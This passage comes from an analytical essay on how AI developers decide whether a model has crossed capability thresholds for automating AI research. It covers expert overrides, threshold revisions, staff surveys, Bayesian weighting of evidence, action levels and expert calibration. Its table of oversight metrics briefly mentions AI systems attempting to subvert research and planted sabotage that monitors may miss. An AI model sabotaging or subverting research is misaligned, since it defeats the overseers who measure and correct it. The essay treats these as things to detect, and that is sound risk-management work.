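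A better option is to let scores, but not opinions, lift a provisional determination. The company could write a harder test, have an outside reviewer approve the passing score before anyone runs the model on it, and lift the determination if the model clearly fails. This costs money and takes time, and for some abilities nobody may be able to write such a test, in which case the safeguards would stay in place. That is tolerable if they amount to a risk report and good security, but much less so if they include a halt to development. False alarms also matter less when models improve quickly, because a model that needs the safeguards may arrive only a few months after one that triggered them too early.

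A company that knows its experts can't overrule a high score also has a reason to set the bar too high. Suppose the bar is so high that the test catches only 30% of crossings, with 2% false alarms. Accepting an alarm from either the test or the experts then catches 72% of crossings, down from 88%, with false alarms at about 17%. This still catches more crossings than the experts alone. Experts can correct a bar that is too high but not one that is too low, so companies will inevitably have some incentive to set bars high. Publishing each bar with the scores of human professionals on the same test would at least make an absurd one easy to spot.

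The company can also keep the rule and rewrite the threshold. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February 24 and July 8, 2026, although most of the changes concerned other matters. Even a clarification can determine whether a threshold has been crossed. In April, Anthropic specified that the threshold meant doubled progress in capabilities, not doubled productivity among researchers, and said the edit did not significantly change the policy's substance. But if the threshold had meant researcher productivity, the fourfold gain that its staff reported that month would have been well over it. The chosen reading fits the policy's purpose better, and there is no evidence that the company chose it to avoid a crossing. Still, when a company clarifies a threshold just before a difficult assessment, readers can't easily tell whether it did so to avoid crossing it.

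Banning companies from ever loosening thresholds would probably backfire. thezvi argues that if a company can never make a rule more lenient, it can never risk making one strict. He wants companies to need much stronger reasons for changing a rule, especially when an event is pending, and thinks they should accept some real drawbacks from rules they now consider mistaken.

The company could also make revisions to its thresholds one-directional. A stricter threshold could take effect at once, while a looser one would apply only to models whose testing began at least 90 days after it was published. For a year after any change, the company would also report what it would have concluded under the old wording. Anthropic retired its entry-level researcher threshold in February 2026, so under this rule it would still have had to say in April whether Mythos Preview met it. Some surveyed employees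 thought at the time that the model already did or soon might.

The same delay would have to apply to changes in what a company must do once a threshold is crossed. Otherwise, the company could leave the threshold alone, remove the safeguards attached to it, and comply with a one-directional rule without being constrained by it.

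## Proposals for explicit decision rules

Even if experts can override a result in only one direction, a company still has to decide how much weight to give each piece of evidence. Anthropic did this for staff surveys in 2025 with a rule that a model had not reached the entry-level researcher threshold if fewer than half of the participants said it could replace such a researcher and the median uplift was below 3×. In the Opus 4.5 system card, Anthropic called the survey a new evaluation and said it expected the survey and the rule to change meaningfully.

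### The majority rule and a dissenting quarter

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, commenting on that system card, summarised the rule slightly differently. In his version, most of the surveyed employees have to say no to replacement, and most have to put the uplift below 3×. The two versions can give different results when some people are undecided. For example, eight yes answers, eight no answers and two undecided would meet Anthropic's first condition but not Greenblatt's.

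Greenblatt objected that a model could satisfy the rule and still have a large chance of being over the threshold. If a quarter of employees thought the model could do a junior researcher's job, he would consider that strong evidence of a substantial chance that it could.

A calculation with invented figures supports him. Suppose that 40% of experienced users would say yes about a model that can do the job, and 5% would wrongly say yes about a model that can't. Four yes answers from 16 people are then about 16 times as likely if the model can do the job:

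(0.40 / 0.05)⁴ × (0.60 / 0.95)¹² ≈ 16.5

This assumes that the 16 people judge independently. If their views overlap so much that they provide only as much information as four people, one of whom says yes, the factor falls to about 2. The survey would still make it more likely that the model has crossed the threshold, yet Anthropic's rule would have counted the same answers as ruling that out. With independent answers, three yeses out of 16 would already point slightly towards crossing, but the rule treated any number below eight as reassuring.

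Greenblatt agreed with Anthropic that Opus 4.5 was very likely below the threshold. But he based this on METR's time horizons and on the assumption that the model was not a big jump from earlier ones, and he would have been much less sure with only the system card. He recommended lowering the limit on dissent, publishing the exact survey questions and giving participants at least a week or two of access to the model. He also wanted harder tests, with tasks that take a person a week or two and that Anthropic's junior researchers can complete fairly reliably.

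### Bars and formulas fixed before testing

A company that sets a threshold before testing also has to decide in advance what follows from each result. For Anthropic's second suite of research tasks, a score above the threshold called for "closer scrutiny", but the company did not specify what that scrutiny would have to find. It therefore had no rule for what to conclude when Opus 4.5 narrowly passed.

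Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, propose a formula that gives an answer either way. It compares a company's newest frontier model with an earlier one that is at least three months older:

r = (C₂ − C₁) / (t₂ − t₁)

Here C₁ and C₂ are the models' scores on a capability index, and t₁ and t₂ are their release dates. The company has crossed the threshold if r is at least five times r₀, the company's rate of improvement in an early baseline period. The baseline period has to stay fixed, because if it moved, a steady acceleration would keep raising r₀ and might never trigger the rule.

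Anterola and colleagues chose these numbers so that the rule would fit the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Three months at five times the normal pace produce 15 months of progress, 12 more than usual. A year at twice the normal pace also produces 12 extra months.

They then applied the formula to Claude Mythos Preview. It scored 161 on Anthropic's index, 16 points more than Opus 4.5 had scored 134 days earlier, or 43.6 points a year. The rate between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had been 16.4 points a year. The ratio of the two rates is 2.66, so the model did not cross the threshold, which would have required a score of about 175.

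If the formula required a factor of 2 instead of 5, Mythos Preview would have crossed the threshold. Anthropic concluded in April 2026 that it had not, because it credited human researchers with the acceleration, whereas the formula does not consider causes. Anterola and colleagues suggest checking whether training compute or scores on AI research tests changed at the same time. They also argue that faster progress may justify stronger safeguards whatever caused it, because it brings other AI risks closer. Ignoring the cause would remove the hardest judgment from the determination, but a company could then cross the threshold just by buying more chips.

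### A probability and an action level

Anthropic's earlier policy did not specify what probability counted as "unlikely". According to the policy text quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer had to decide whether the company had "sufficiently established that we are unlikely to reach" the threshold. One officer might take "unlikely" to mean 5% and the other 40%. Verdicts can be ambiguous in the same way. In July 2026, Anthropic wrote that Opus 5 "does not cross" its threshold for automated research, which a reader could take to mean a 1% chance that it does or a 30% chance.

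Medical researchers have a way to connect probabilities to decisions. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%, but not otherwise. That threshold means he considers a missed cancer four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy.

The same reasoning works for a capability threshold. Let p be the chance that a model has crossed, M the cost of a miss and F the cost of a false alarm. Doing without safeguards has an expected cost of pM, and applying them has an expected cost of (1 − p)F. Applying them is therefore better when

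p > F / (M + F)

If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, the action level is 20%. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* derives the same figure for a cancer. If a miss is nine times as bad, the action level is 10%. Mowshowitz implicitly used that ratio when he argued that a 10% chance of having crossed the threshold is enough to place a model at the higher safety level.

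A probability is of little use without a threshold for action. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* gives the example of a doctor who knows that a patient's risk is 40% but can't decide on a biopsy without knowing whether that is high or low. The guide adds that the threshold is lower when the treatment is more effective. Different AI safeguards likewise need different thresholds. A written risk report takes little effort, so a company might require one at a probability of 2%, which implies that a miss is 49 times as bad as a false alarm. It might halt development only at 50%, which implies that the two are equally bad.

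An action level also lets a company act when a crossing is only plausible. METR called it plausible that the models of July 2026 had crossed the threshold, while most of the relevant researchers leaned towards "not crossed". Someone who puts the chance at 30% can agree with both, and a 10% action level would then require safeguards. The same level would change how a company uses its estimates of the pace of progress. With the two error sizes used earlier for METR's data, the chance that the pace has at least doubled reaches 10% once the estimate is about 1.63 or 1.44 times the earlier pace. Anthropic's private indicator, at 1.97, was above both values.

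*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that established risk management standards typically use explicit methods to decide how much risk is tolerable, while AI developers mostly rely on capability thresholds. One reason to want an explicit method is that false alarms mostly hurt the company, while a miss would mostly hurt the public. A company deciding alone will probably give misses too little weight relative to false alarms, so a regulator or another outside body should at least have a say in the weighting.

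### Combining tests, a survey and the pace of progress

The company needs a single probability that the model has crossed the threshold to compare with an action level. To estimate this, it can start with the odds that the model has crossed and multiply them by a factor for each piece of evidence. The factor is the chance of seeing that evidence if the model has crossed, divided by the chance of seeing it if the model hasn't. Every input in the table is invented.

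| Evidence | Chance of seeing it if crossed | Chance of seeing it if not crossed | Factor | Odds of crossing afterwards | Probability of crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | – | – | – | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| Saturated tests | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 1.5 to 4 | 27% |
| Survey with no yes answers | 30% | 60% | 0.5 | 0.75 to 4 | 16% |
| Faster pace of progress | 60% | 30% | 2 | 1.5 to 4 | 27% |

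There is a 27% chance that the model has crossed the threshold. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the action level is 10%, which this exceeds. The company can therefore say without contradiction that the model probably hasn't crossed the threshold and that the safeguards apply.

People who disagree about the inputs can still agree on what to do. With this evidence, an officer who started at 10% would end at 14%, and one who started at 30% would end at 39%. Both would be above the action level, as would anyone who started above about 7%. Anyone who thinks a miss is more than 2.7 times as bad as a false alarm would also apply the safeguards.

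Multiplying the factors is correct only if each one reflects just what its evidence adds to the evidence already counted. This is easy to get wrong when the evidence comes from the same people. Anthropic has cited survey answers, impressions from daily use and examples of failure, all from staff who use the same models with much the same tools. Suppose the company gave each of these a factor of 0.5. The odds would fall to 0.375 to 4, or a probability of 8.6%, and the safeguards would no longer apply. If the impressions and failures only repeated the survey answers, the correct probability would still be 27%.

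The same mistake can exaggerate the danger. If the company added reports of high uplift and a rise in merged code, each with a factor of 2, the probability would rise to 60%, even though both may just be other signs of the faster progress it has already counted.

When two pieces of evidence overlap only partly, experts have to estimate how likely the second is once they know the first. Suppose that after a survey with no yes answers, staff impressions would be negative 90% of the time if the model had crossed the threshold and 95% of the time if it hadn't. The impressions should then get a factor of 0.95, not 0.5, and lower the probability only from 27% to 26%. For decisions about cyber thresholds, *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes Bayesian networks, which are diagrams in which experts draw an arrow between any two things that depend on each other and then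 estimate how strong the dependence is. Anterola and colleagues skip this step in their own model of cyberattacks, and acknowledge that it leaves out the correlation between an attack's stages.

### Scoring the experts

The factors in such a calculation have to come from people, and some people judge probabilities much better than others. Roger Cooke's Classical Model is a method for identifying the better judges. *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* explains that experts answer the questions of interest along with calibration questions from their field, whose answers are known. The organisers then combine the answers, giving more weight to experts who did well on the calibration questions.

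Hanea and Nane, in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, describe the two scores behind the weights. The calibration score measures whether the truth falls inside an expert's ranges as often as it should. An expert whose 90% ranges contain the true answer to only four questions out of ten is badly overconfident, because a well-calibrated expert would do that poorly on about one in 7,000 sets of ten questions. The information score rewards narrow ranges, because very wide ones would avoid overconfidence but tell the company little.

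An AI company could write calibration questions about its own work, such as how long a colleague's next task will take with AI, how many of last week's agent-written changes reviewers will reject, or what the next model will score on a particular test. The developers in METR's 2025 trial would have done badly on the first question, because they thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

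The weights can decide a close case. Suppose the action level is 10% and three experts put the chance of a crossing at 5%, 10% and 40%. The average is 18% with equal weights, but it falls to 9.5%, just under the action level, if the experts are weighted 70%, 20% and 10% based on their records.

Weighting experts by performance beat equal weighting in 32 of 33 professional studies between 2006 and March 2015, when judged on the same questions used to set the weights. The advantage is smaller on new questions. Asking experts for full distributions also helps. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) report a 29% improvement in predictions from pooling these distributions with equal weights and taking the median. Since Hanea and Nane call the Classical Model fairly demanding, a company short of time could start with equal weights and record everyone's predictions for later use.

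People who predict task times accurately may still misjudge whether a model could replace a research department. Nobody can score their answers to that question until a model has clearly done it, so the calibration questions should resemble it as closely as possible. For example, predicting whether an agent will finish a three-week project is better practice than predicting its score on a short test.

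The Delphi method relies on revision instead of track records. Experts answer privately, an organiser circulates all the estimates and reasons without names, and everyone answers again, often for several rounds. Anonymity lets a junior engineer disagree with the chief executive without knowing whose estimate it is. Anthropic followed up only with the staff who had given high answers to its Opus 4.6 survey. In a Delphi study, those with low answers would also have had to consider the opposing reasons. However, people may move towards the group's average just because it is the average, so agreement in the last round is weak evidence that the group is right. Publishing the first-round answers as well would show how much people had moved.

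Anterola and colleagues want Delphi panels on biological risk to include people with different kinds of expertise, such as weapons specialists and defenders. A panel on AI research could likewise include infrastructure engineers, managers who assign work to junior staff, and researchers from outside the company.

### Formulas and unaided judgment since Meehl

Even well-calibrated experts can be inconsistent when they combine many pieces of evidence in their heads. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies that compared experts' predictions of outcomes such as academic performance and parole violations with those of statistical formulas. *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence* reports that the formulas consistently did better, and that clinical psychologists reacted with hostility and disbelief.

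Later reviews mostly supported Meehl. According to *Assessing the Predictive Validity of Risk Assessment Tools in Child Health*, a review of 136 studies concluded that the vast majority favoured formulas. *A Tutorial on Mechanical Decision-Making for Personnel and Educational Selection* suggests that practitioners still resist formulas partly because many do not see their own decisions as suboptimal. A company that makes a few capability determinations a year, and rarely learns whether they were right, has even less chance to notice flaws in its decisions.

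The evidence is less uniform for combining formulas with judgment. *Interest of a Joint Use of Two Diagnostic Tools of Burnout* cites some studies where tests did at least as well as clinical judgment and others where judgment did better. *Betting Against the Odds*, a study of how corrections staff override risk scores, reports that early formulas for offenders had to be extended because they left out risk factors that can change over time. A formula for AI could similarly miss a new model's danger if none of the formula's inputs measured it.

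The case for formulas is also weaker in AI than in Meehl's studies. There is no record of past crossings to fit a formula to, so experts would have to choose the weights, which removes much of the reason to expect the formula to be more accurate than the experts.

One possible substitute is a formula derived from the experts' decisions, a technique called bootstrapping. The experts would judge perhaps 40 invented cases with different test scores, survey results and rates of progress, and a statistician would find the weights that best reproduce their judgments. The formula would apply the same weights to every case, so its results would not vary from day to day, as the experts' judgments can, or be influenced by knowledge of the launch date.

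The results of bootstrapping are mixed. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, a meta-analysis, includes a study in which clinical psychologists judged patients' intelligence from psychological tests, and the formula's accuracy, measured as a correlation, was 0.11 higher than theirs. In another study, experts estimated IQ from responses to inkblots, and the formula's accuracy was 0.14 to 0.17 lower than theirs. For a capability determination, the technique seems more useful as a check than as a rule. If the officers' verdict on a real model differs from their own formula's, they should explain what is unusual about the case.

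### Fourteen metrics without a rule

Any formula also needs inputs that measure the right things. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for tracking how far AI has automated AI research, how fast AI is progressing and whether people can still oversee the work.

| Type | Metrics | A problem with interpreting them |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | Scores on AI research tests; AI alone compared with people and mixed teams; share of planted sabotage that oversight systems catch; tests for misaligned behaviour; yearly fall in the computing power needed for a given performance | Tests leave out vague goals and long projects |
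| Surveys | Staff views on AI use and productivity; AI's role in high-stakes decisions | People may overrate new tools, or stop noticing a benefit they are used to |
| Daily operations | How researchers spend their time; defects in AI-generated work; attempts by AI systems to subvert research | Time use may change because the company's priorities do |
| Organisation | Number of researchers and the spread in their performance; how the company divides its computing power; computing's share of research spending; what AI systems may do without approval | Spending on computing may rise because of bigger training runs or higher prices |

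Chan and colleagues set no cut-offs or weights for these metrics and no rule for combining them, though they consider the metrics most useful together. For example, they would be concerned if AI played a growing part in high-stakes decisions while defects in its work increased. A company using the metrics would still have to decide how large an increase matters and what to do about it.

A simple weighted sum would probably work badly because equal increases in automation can speed up research by very different amounts. If AI does its share of the work almost instantly and people do the rest at their old pace, raising AI's share from 90% to 95% doubles the speed of research, while raising it from 20% to 25% makes research only about 7% faster. Chan and colleagues warn that automating the last human bottleneck could greatly speed up progress while barely changing the metrics.

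Some metrics can move in an unexpected direction as automation advances. Although a falling number of researchers suggests automation, a company may hire more of them until shortly before it needs none, because people become more valuable while they are still needed for a few essential tasks. A formula that counted every new researcher as evidence against automation would then give false reassurance when automation was nearly complete.

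The oversight metrics could inform the estimate of costs instead of the probability. Whether staff catch most defects in AI-generated work is weak evidence of whether progress has doubled, but if they start to miss more defects, an undetected crossing becomes more dangerous, and the company should lower its action level. The thresholds that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind use for AI research include no such adjustment. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies start with the oversight metrics that are easiest to collect: how researchers spend their time, AI's role in high-stakes decisions and what AI systems may do without approval.

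### Gaming, changing tests and false precision

A company that knows the exact rule can adjust its behaviour to stay just below the threshold. Suppose a model gained 31 points over its predecessor in 134 days. Using Anthropic's baseline, the formula of Anterola and colleagues would put its rate of improvement at 5.16 times normal, above the threshold. If the company released the model five days later, the figure would be 4.98, below the threshold. Anterola and colleagues recognise that companies could delay releases and suggest that outside auditors may need to observe capabilities directly. They would prefer to use the date when a model became available inside the company, but that date isn't always public. Chan and colleagues also worry that companies could understate automation for fear of government intervention, and suggest hiring outside organisations to collect the data.

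A company could also choose its probability factors after seeing the results. It can guard against this by writing down the factor for every possible result beforehand, which also exposes one-sided tests. In the worked example, a survey with no yes answers has a factor of 0.5, because that result has a 30% chance if the model has crossed and a 60% chance if it hasn't. The chances of at least one yes answer are therefore 70% and 40%, which gives that result a factor of 1.75. A company that treats a survey without yes answers as reassuring can't consistently explain away every yes answer it gets.

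Changes in the tests are harder to deal with. A rule written for one set of tests stops being useful once models saturate them, and Kinniment and colleagues found in November 2026 that the relevant abilities were getting harder to measure. Anterola and colleagues partly avoid this problem by using an index that can accept new benchmarks. They cite evidence that its slope doesn't depend much on which benchmarks it includes, but acknowledge that each addition needs a new check. Better scaffolds cause a similar problem because they may raise new models' scores more than those of the old models that set the baseline. A rule could require the company to run the old and new tests on the same few models before switching, so that outsiders can see whether the switch itself changes the result.

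The most common complaint about numerical rules is false precision, and it applies to the worked example, whose result of 27% was calculated entirely from guesses. If the starting estimate could be anywhere from 10% to 30%, and each of the three factors could be 1.5 times too high or too low, the result could be anywhere from 5% to 68%. METR and Anthropic's own researchers had far better evidence in autumn 2026 and were still significantly uncertain about how to combine it.

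This uncertainty remains even if the numbers are left out. An officer who concludes from the same evidence that a model "does not cross" has made similar guesses without writing them down, so nobody else can dispute the size of each factor. The company could publish the whole range and identify which inputs would change the decision. In the example, most of the range is above the 10% action level, and the result falls below it only if several inputs are wrong in the same direction.

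Greenblatt thought it would be fairly reasonable for Anthropic to admit that evaluating capabilities well was too hard, that it had bigger worries and that it was making a best guess with little assurance. A decision rule can cover such uncertainty too, by setting in advance which safeguards apply when the range is too wide to tell whether the probability is above or below the action level.
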